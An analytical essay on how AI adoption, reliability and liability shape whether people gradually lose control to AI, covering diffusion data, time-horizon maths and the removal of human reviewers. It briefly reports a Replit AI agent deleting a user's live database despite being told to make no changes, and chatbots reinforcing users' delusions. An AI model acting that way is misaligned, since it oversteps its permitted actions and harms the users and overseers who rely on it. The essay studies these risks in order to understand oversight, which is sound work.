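People can also have a technology and barely use it. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, while a chatbot may be free, and the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend on either. In an interview with O'Reilly, the technology publisher, Narayanan noted that about a year after the release of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using them daily.

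Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to increase indefinitely, but they think people will lose control only if AI also gains power, which depends on how people deploy it. They expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition puts particular pressure on those jobs, because supervision takes time. Slow adoption delays that pressure without removing it.

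Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation depends more on people and organisations than on capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They would like to speed up the trials too, which makes sense for patients but also shows that delays aren't a reliable protection, since people have good reasons to remove them.

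### Electric motors on old shafts

The main precedent for slow diffusion is electric power. The economic historian Paul David turned to its history in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

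A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. Many of the first owners to switch to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shafts, the belts and the building, and gained little.

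The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter single-storey factories, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes required new buildings. Owners also had to hire, train and manage people differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Nobody knew the best arrangement in advance, so each industry had to experiment. Scrapping a working steam-powered factory was also expensive, and many owners waited.

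Most firms that use AI seem to have added it without reorganizing their work around it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a survey that the US Census Bureau conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the businesses using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. Only 15% had built new workflows, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Among those using generative AI, 85% listed writing or editing documents and email among their biggest uses.

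The infrastructure for AI is arriving unusually fast. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in it will average about 3.6% of national output a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on electrification, railways or highways during their booms. But power stations also came long before the factories that made good use of them, and building a data centre doesn't change how a hospital works. A better reason to doubt that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is that AI may be able to help people redesign their workplaces, which electric motors couldn't do.

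### Many users, few hours

The Census Bureau sends its AI use survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December 2026 that 25.0% of American establishments used AI, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The overall figure was 3.7% in September 2023, but part of the rise comes from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. When it began asking about any business function, the figure jumped from about 10% to about 18%.

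The Bureau has since changed the wording again, and because of an executive order it has called AI "Super Intelligence" in the survey since 19 October (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new name may affect the answers. In Willison's chart, which uses the earlier wording, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% of those with five to nine.

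Other surveys find more users. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69% of whose firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. In Gallup's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% used it daily (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Frequent users reported spending less time on searching and writing, but most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. A separate two-year study that Gallup helped to run found that 28% of employees used AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*).

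The surveys are more consistent than their headline figures suggest. AI has reached a large share of workplaces, but most people who have it use it for a small part of their work. Lee Vinsel told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*).

### Jobs, profits and output

In the Census survey that Tabarrok describes, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months. Of the rest, slightly more reported an increase than a decrease. Weighting the answers by number of employees makes almost no difference. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity. The same executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years,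 while employees expected it to add 0.5%.

A manager's answer can miss people the firm never hired. If a company uses AI instead of hiring two graduates, its total employment doesn't change. Payroll records can show such losses across many firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. After adjusting for changes affecting whole firms, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

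Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reached a different result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The study covers weaker AI than firms can buy in 2026. Its result doesn't contradict the American one, because an effect on young Americans looking for their first job could disappear in an average across Danish workers of all ages. The American result is more open to other explanations, since interest rates rose and technology firms cut back on hiring at about the time chatbots appeared.

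In a more recent review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judged AI's effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed. They did most of their analysis by June 2026 and attributed the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs, whose figures Lichtenberg reports, estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. At that rate, the loss would be roughly 130,000 jobs a year, in a country with about 160 million.

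In McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share was no longer growing, even though more companies were using AI.

AI's clearest effect on national output comes from building it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate that data centre construction had raised output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6%. The estimate excludes any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are just beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

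Gradual disempowerment would require workers to lose their economic leverage, and so far, as a group, they have lost little of it. But employment figures are a poor guide to who makes the decisions. If a bank's loan officers all keep their jobs but start approving whatever its AI recommends, the employment figures don't change.

### Half the new songs, few of the listeners

Culture seemed to need the least capable AI, because people already accept cheap songs and pictures that aren't as good as the best human work. Music shows that AI can produce a lot without having much influence. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Such tracks account for only 1–3% of listening on the service.

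AI tracks' 1% to 3% share of all streams may overstate how much people listen to them. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from bots that play songs to collect royalties. If 85% were fraudulent now, real people's listening to AI tracks would be 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's own policy partly explains this result. The company labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so many users never come across one. New songs of any kind also compete with decades of old favourites. A service that recommended AI music because it was cheaper might well give it a much larger audience. Deezer's figures therefore can't show whether people would reject AI music if they heard it, but they show that a company's policy can keep AI's share of attention below its share of production.

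### When people fight back

Deezer's policy works against the spread of AI music. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out responses of this kind. Feedback can reinforce a change, as when firms that use AI grow and force their rivals to use it too, or hold it back, as when job losses lead to strikes and then to new laws. Jedlička finds only reinforcing feedback in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, where society slides towards catastrophe almost without opposition.

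He expects people to respond to what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs may matter more than whether AI caused them. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. If what a few companies announce can change that much in five months, public anger could rise or fall well before employment does.

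Beliefs matter most when people organise around them. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs forming over AI. One would depend on AI for its income and defend it, and the other would have lost work or independence to it. The first bloc could include people with no interest in computers, such as construction workers who build data centres. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have grown by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the general trend in construction.

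Close relationships with AI could split people further. Some who grow up with AI as a companion or tutor may become attached to it and defend it politically, while others may feel that it restricts them and rebel. Countries also have different institutions. The European Union's labour protections might soften the shock of job displacement, and the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI directly. Jedlička therefore expects countries to take different paths, which makes permanent, worldwide disempowerment less likely. Military and economic competition between countries would make it more likely.

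He calls the most extreme case a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of superhuman AI changes society so much that it redirects AI's development before such AI exists. A prediction that AI will take over could then alarm people enough that they prevent the takeover.

Jedlička is right that conflict deserves more attention, but he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss both revolt and how institutions check each other. They argue that automated security forces would put down a revolt. Automating those forces would require considerably more capable AI than automating office work. If AI displaces workers before a government can automate its police and army, then for a time people will have reason to revolt while the state still needs human police and soldiers to stop them.

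Jedlička's historical examples also support the other side. The loom breakers lost, and he accepts that their direct impact was short-lived. He also accepts that protests against AI are currently too small to halt it, and that suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades. Since he gives no probabilities, his paper makes a stronger case that other futures are possible than that gradual disempowerment is unlikely.

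In October, Collyns (2026) described in *Data Centers* how the surge in data-centre construction was boosting the American economy while meeting heated opposition. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and the news organisation Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

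Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the votes are weak evidence of whether people object to handing decisions to AI. A company that can't build in one county can also try the next. But enough local refusals would make computing scarcer and AI more expensive, which would make AI less competitive with human workers. People can slow AI this way without agreeing on, or even thinking about, the danger of losing control.

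### New firms and self-installing AI

The firms that adopt AI fastest may matter more than the average firm. If firms that reorganise around AI are much more productive, they will take customers from the rest, and the economy can change even if most managers never choose to reorganise. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use in younger and more productive firms, which fits this argument, although productive firms may just be quicker to try anything new.

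A firm that starts with AI has no old workflows to replace and no staff to retrain. Similarly, factories adopted electricity earliest in expanding industries, where owners were putting up new buildings anyway. Electrification still took decades, but a software company or an accountancy practice can start without building a factory.

New AI-based firms can reach half of a market without older firms having to reform, but how much time this saves depends on how fast the new firms grow. Suppose they start with 1% of the market and the other firms' sales stay constant. They will need about eighteen years to reach half if they grow by 30% a year, or about seven if they double every year.

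This kind of competition puts less pressure on governments. Nobody can set up a faster tax office to compete with the existing one, and a new bank or hospital needs a licence. States do compete with each other, but a badly run state can survive for a very long time. Firms could therefore automate much of the economy while ministries and courts still relied mostly on human work. People could then still intervene through these institutions, as long as they did so before the institutions automated too.

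AI might also do the work of reorganising. It could interview employees and write down what they know, connect old computer systems, redesign a workflow, and train the staff to use it. Electrification was slow partly because factory owners had to redesign the work and change how they trained people, and a motor couldn't help with either. If AI gets good at this, faster progress in capability would speed up adoption too, and the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as separate would start to merge.

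They reply first that AI can't learn some things without trying them on real people and institutions, and that society won't allow such experiments to grow very fast. Their second reply concerns open-ended work, where success is hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that the leading AI agents had produced on their own. Reorganising a company is similarly open-ended. But the tests date from mid-2026 and AI has improved quickly since, so this reply could soon be out of date.

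Critics also question whether AI has to learn each field separately. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on *AI as Normal Technology*, the paper implies that each advance must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. The essay mentions the alternative that an AI with superhuman coding ability might have picked up general skills, such as planning and project management, that carry over to other work with little further feedback. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies. Electricity, for example, also spread slowly, but it could not take over the management of a factory.

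Some effects of AI can occur before organisations adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's own companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, points out that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions, surprised most observers. A person can start confiding in a chatbot without a budget or a committee's approval, so people's private lives may change faster than the economy or the state.

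### Telling a lag from a barrier

Slow adoption of AI could be due to a lag or a barrier. If it is a lag, organisations will eventually use AI for everything it does well, even if AI stops improving. If it is a barrier, people keep their roles for a reason that time alone may not remove, such as a law, a liability rule or customers' preference for a human. Electricity took forty years to be adopted, so a decade of little change in AI use wouldn't show which explanation is right. Comparing firms and places gives an answer sooner.

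| What to compare | If the delay is a lag | If it is a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| New and old firms in the same trade | New firms need far fewer people for the same output | New firms need about as many people as old ones |
| Firms that have used AI for one year and for five | Those with five years hand over many more tasks | Both stop at about the same point |
| Places with strict and lenient laws | The gap closes as organisations gain experience | The gap lasts as long as the laws differ |
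| Firms before and after they get better AI | Gains grow as firms reorganise | Gains stay small even after firms reorganise |

The evidence so far leans towards a lag for ordinary office work. Adoption in December 2026 was 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier, and 28.2% of establishments expected to use AI within the next six months. Tabarrok reports that among firms where AI has taken over tasks from employees, the share handing over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the winters of 2023–24 and 2025–26, and the share handing over "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%. But only about a tenth of firms with AI have handed over employees' tasks to it, and growth in use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees.

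Barriers to adoption are easier to find where people have made rules. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice and continued resistance to driverless cars, even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Better AI doesn't remove such barriers by itself, so people could keep some decisions even if AI became superhuman. But if AI made people poorer and less influential in the rest of the economy, they would find it harder to defend the laws that reserve decisions for them, and companies that stood to gain from repeal would have more money to spend on it.

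## How reliable AI must be before organisations remove the human

A company that starts using AI usually keeps someone to check the results. People begin to lose control when that person leaves, or stays but approves everything. A manager's decision to stop checking depends on more than how often the AI is right, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose two programs each decide 98% of insurance claims correctly, but one errs by overpaying $20 and the other by refusing to pay for cancer treatment. An insurer could sensibly stop checking the first program years before the second.

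### From half the time to nearly always

The time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, pays professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks, times them, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50% time horizon of ten hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

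Few managers would leave an AI unchecked if half its results were wrong. They need to know how short a task must be for the AI to succeed almost every time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, the task lengths at which AIs succeed 99% of the time, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. An AI that gets through ten hours of work half the time gets through twenty hours a quarter of the time. If *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate *p* is:

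*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5

So an AI that succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For 99.9%, the tasks must be ten times shorter again. Ord thought the model roughly fitted METR's data because long tasks are chains of steps in which one failure ruins the whole task, and because AI agents were bad at recovering from their mistakes.

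The model turned out to be too generous about short tasks. Gus Hamilton fitted the data with a curve in which the success rate on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). Here *s* sets the scale and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. At *k* = 1 it is constant, and below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction in February 2026. For an AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours, it makes a large difference:

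| Success rate needed | Task length, constant failure rate | Task length, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | half a minute |

METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

Measured 80% horizons also tend to be shorter than a constant failure rate implies. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A constant failure rate would put the model's 80% horizon at nearly four hours, but METR's figure was a little over one hour. METR's choice of curve could explain much of the gap. METR (2026) calculated that other reasonable curves would cut recent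 models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full, Opus 4.6 would have a 50% horizon of about eight hours and an 80% horizon of a little over two, close to what Ord's original model predicts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If this means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes with a constant failure rate, or two minutes with *k* at 0.6. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI would go from 99% to 99.9% reliability on a task of fixed length in about a year, or in twenty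 months with *k* at 0.6. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord expected the same step to take two years.

These estimates assume that shorter tasks are easier for AI, which isn't always true. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI that often fails at 30-minute tasks would fail almost as often at 3-minute ones, so a firm couldn't make it reliable just by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

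### Where in the task it goes wrong

A manager who can check a long job only once needs to know when the AI is most likely to fail. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a value of *k* below 1, which seems to mean that failure is most likely at the start, could result just from mixing easy and hard tasks.

For example, suppose an AI has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one. With equal numbers of both, it succeeds at about 75% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same hourly failure rate, it would succeed at 56% of two-hour tasks, but it succeeds at 62% because it still completes nearly all the easy ones. The hourly failure rate therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it stays constant within each task. Real results are often mixed in this way. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to three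 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

Repeated runs of the same task also give evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate were constant, completing a one-hour task four times in a row would be as hard as completing one similar four-hour task, so requiring four successes would cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. In METR's data, the horizon shrinks by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means the failure rate rises as a task goes on, whereas Hamilton's curve suggests that it falls.

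But one of those assumptions is that the beginning of a long task is no harder than a short task on its own. In four experiments with two freely available models, Zhao found that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps. So a firm can't yet tell from time horizons whether to put its one check near the beginning or the end of a task.

### Benchmarks and real work

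Everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that software can score. METR compares an eight-hour task to eight hours' work by a new employee or contractor who knows little about the project, rather than by an experienced colleague. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these estimates could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would hardly affect how fast they double.

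OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported how well agents did the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models. A single average for "AI research" would hide the fact that training-run checks might soon need no reviewer, while the complex coding tasks need one almost every time.

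If the failure rate were constant, 46% success on three-hour tasks would imply 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the task length for 80% success at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. A projection from METR's benchmark gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, though the ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models on both measures. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, which would make the AI look worse than it is. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that AI fell short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six leading models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

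### What a reviewer is worth

A simple rule can illustrate how good an AI has to be before its reviewer goes. It pays a firm to keep the reviewer as long as:

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

Suppose an insurer's AI decides claims, and each mistake that gets through costs the insurer $500. A human reviewer costs $4 a claim and catches 60% of the mistakes. If the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the reviewer prevents an average of $6 in losses per claim, so she is worth keeping. If it gets 0.5% wrong, she prevents only $1.50, and the insurer saves money by removing her. The break-even error rate is about 1.3%.

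The rule does not depend on how well people would decide the claims themselves. An AI could be good enough to work without a reviewer even if it made more mistakes than an experienced human, and a superhuman AI might still need checking if its rare mistakes were expensive enough. If a mistake cost $50, the insurer could drop the reviewer at an error rate of 13%. If it cost $50,000, the insurer could do so only if the AI got fewer than one claim in 7,500 wrong.

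An AI with a 50% horizon of ten hours reaches the 1.3% error rate on tasks of about 12 minutes if its failure rate is constant, but only on tasks of about 50 seconds if *k* is 0.6. Since it is uncertain which curve is right, a firm could use the wrong one and stop checking years too early. Review also becomes the obvious cost to cut as AI gets cheaper. If the AI needs 20 cents of computing to decide a claim, the $4 review is 95% of the total cost.

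Firms may also remove reviewers too early because they don't bear all the losses from mistakes. Suppose each mistake on a claim costs the insurer $500 and the customer another $1,500, and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes. At an error rate of 0.5%, a $4 review prevents $6 of losses on average, so it is worthwhile for the insurer and customer combined. But it saves the insurer only $1.50, so the insurer drops it. The insurer also ignores the loss to everyone else if so many firms drop review that few people still know how to judge a claim.

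### When a human makes the results worse

A reviewer is useful only if she catches mistakes without adding many of her own. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

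Whether people and AI did better together depended on which was better alone. When people classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to trust the AI, while those who are worse at it overrule correct answers. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more reviewers may now make the AI less accurate, as people did with the hotel reviews. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, and most reviewers make decisions.

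The reviewer's own mistakes can remove most of her benefit to the insurer. If the AI's error rate is 2% and she wrongly changes 1% of its correct decisions, at a cost of $500 each, her mistakes cost the insurer an average of $4.90 a claim. This reduces her benefit from $6 a claim to $1.10, much less than her pay.

Reviewers can also get worse over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who look for precancerous growths in the colon. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. If reliance on AI halved the share of mistakes that the insurer's reviewer catches, she would save only $3 a claim at the 2% error rate, and the insurer could let her go even though the AI had not improved.

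### Checking only the doubtful cases

Firms can also check only some of the AI's work. Suppose the insurer's AI flags a tenth of the claims as doubtful, and these include nine tenths of its mistakes. Averaged over all claims, reviewing only the flagged ones costs 40 cents a claim and saves $5.40 at the 2% error rate. The insurer gains $5 a claim, compared with $2 when it reviews everything, and needs a tenth as many reviewers.

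In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the MASAI trial, which covered more than 100,000 women, AI sent most scans to one radiologist and those with the highest risk to two. The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and the clinics found 29% more cancers. Every scan still had at least one human reader, so the trial supports removing the second reader for most scans but doesn't show whether the first could be removed too.

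This arrangement depends on the AI indicating well when it is likely to be wrong. A test of accuracy alone doesn't measure that, which is one reason to measure reliability separately. Rabanser and colleagues found in early 2026 that recent gains in AI capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends assessing everything an agent does during a task, because an agent can reach the correct result and still do harm along the way, such as deleting a file. For agents that act in the outside world, it also recommends measuring how well people can recover from a failure and keep the agent under control. A firm may reasonably leave an unreliable agent unsupervised if the firm can undo whatever the agent does.

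### Taking the driver out of the taxi

Driverless taxis are a clear example of removing a person from work where mistakes can kill. Waymo, whose cars have a strong safety record, tested them for years with someone behind the wheel before removing that person.

A company needs more than a good safety record to remove the driver from a car. To test driverless cars in California, it must have a permit, show that it could pay $5 million in damages, and keep a communication link between each car and a remote operator. Waymo employs people who advise its cars remotely when, for example, a car can't determine whether a lane is closed, but the car does the driving. One employee can help many cars, so Waymo needs far fewer people than if each car had a driver.

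Regulators can also make a single failure far more expensive. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a little over a year later. In the review rule, the loss from this one error included the value of the whole business.

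A small remote team can support a large fleet of driverless cars as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to remote staff for confirmation. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests at the same time that some had to wait for an answer, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams.

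### Customer service and the way back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began hiring human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The AI still did most of the work, and by late 2025 the company credited it with the work of about 850 people.

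Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work its AI had taken over. In 2025 it cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot that was supposed to reduce calls. The staff's union said calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologised in August and offered the employees their jobs back.

Both companies could change course because unhappy customers complain and it takes only weeks to train someone to answer a phone. An organisation is less likely to notice its mistake if the people it harms can't tell that anything went wrong, such as job applicants whom AI wrongly rejects and who never hear why. It may also find nobody to rehire if the work takes years to learn.

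### Code that nobody reads

Some software teams have deliberately stopped reviewing code. In early 2026, the American security company StrongDM described one of its teams, whose rule is that people neither write nor review the code. AI agents write it, and the team checks whether the finished software behaves correctly in test scenarios hidden from the agents.

Tests can miss things that a human reviewer would notice. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the projects' conventions. If AI does all the later maintenance, a firm may not mind that people find the code hard to read, until the AI gets stuck and nobody else understands the program.

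Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of faulty code, so removing the reviewer is less risky, but they can't always restore data. In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database after he had told it to make no changes. Replit then began separating test data from live data automatically, which protects customers without the expense of having someone approve each step. A firm can therefore make an agent safe enough to leave unsupervised by limiting what it can damage, even if it fails as often as before.

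### When every copy makes the same mistake

The review rule uses average losses, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a year and loses $500 on each mistake. If 1% of the decisions are wrong at random, it loses about $50,000 every year and can plan for it. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that a software update makes every decision wrong, the average loss is the same, but the insurer loses nothing for decades and then $5 million at once. Until then its error rate would have been zero, and a manager seeing that record would probably have removed the reviewer.

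Human employees are less likely than copies of an AI system to make the same mistake at once, because they don't all think alike. Human drivers sometimes pass stopped school buses illegally, but Waymo's cars share the same software, so one faulty update can make thousands of them do it on the same day. In late 2025, after schools in Austin, Texas, reported that the cars had repeatedly passed stopped buses illegally, Waymo had to recall the software across its fleet.

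A firm can guard against such failures without reviewing everything. If every claim in a batch is wrong and the reviewer has a separate 60% chance of spotting each mistake, she needs to read only five claims to have a 99% chance of noticing. That is a good reason to keep a few people even when the AI almost never fails. Sampling helps much less if she can't recognise that kind of mistake, since she would then miss it in all five. It also comes too late if the damage happens within seconds. (When many AI systems work together, failures can spread in other ways.)

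### Someone to hold responsible

Liability law gives firms another reason to keep a person involved, because it makes them pay for losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave them wrong information about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The award was only a few hundred dollars, too little on its own to justify having a person check every answer.

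The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective system can therefore claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The rules also cover damaged property and lost data, but someone unfairly refused a loan by an AI would have to rely on other laws. This gives firms more reason to keep human reviewers where AI can injure people than where it can treat them unfairly.

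The law can also encourage firms to keep a human who has little control. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If a firm can avoid liability by having someone sign off each decision, it has a reason to keep that person even when they have ten seconds for each one and almost never disagree with the AI.

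## When managers and governments hand over judgment

An insurer usually finds out within months whether it should have paid a claim, but a council that closes a school may wait ten years to see the effects, and it never sees what would have happened if the school had stayed open. Unlike most labour, judgment also carries authority, which can depend on who exercises it. Parents may accept the closure only because the decision was made by councillors they elected and can vote out.

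It is hard to test whether an AI has good judgment when the results of its decisions are late and uncertain. Suppose 50% of the acquisitions chosen by a company's directors turn out well, compared with 60% of those chosen by an AI. That would be a valuable improvement, but the company would need the results of nearly 400 acquisitions chosen by each to detect it reliably. At ten acquisitions a year, split evenly, the test would take more than 75 years. The directors will have to decide whether to trust the AI long before then, on some other basis.

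### From adviser to sole decider

An organisation can hand over a decision in four steps. Imagine an official who receives 1,000 grant applications a year from small businesses.

| Step | What the AI does | What the official does | Applications she judges herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Comments on each application | Reads and decides every one | 1,000 |
| Default option | Recommends an answer that stands unless she changes it | Signs them all and reads those she has time for | 100 |
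| Decider with a human veto | Decides and informs the applicants | Can reverse a decision, usually after a complaint | 20 |
| Sole decider | Decides | Works on something else | 0 |

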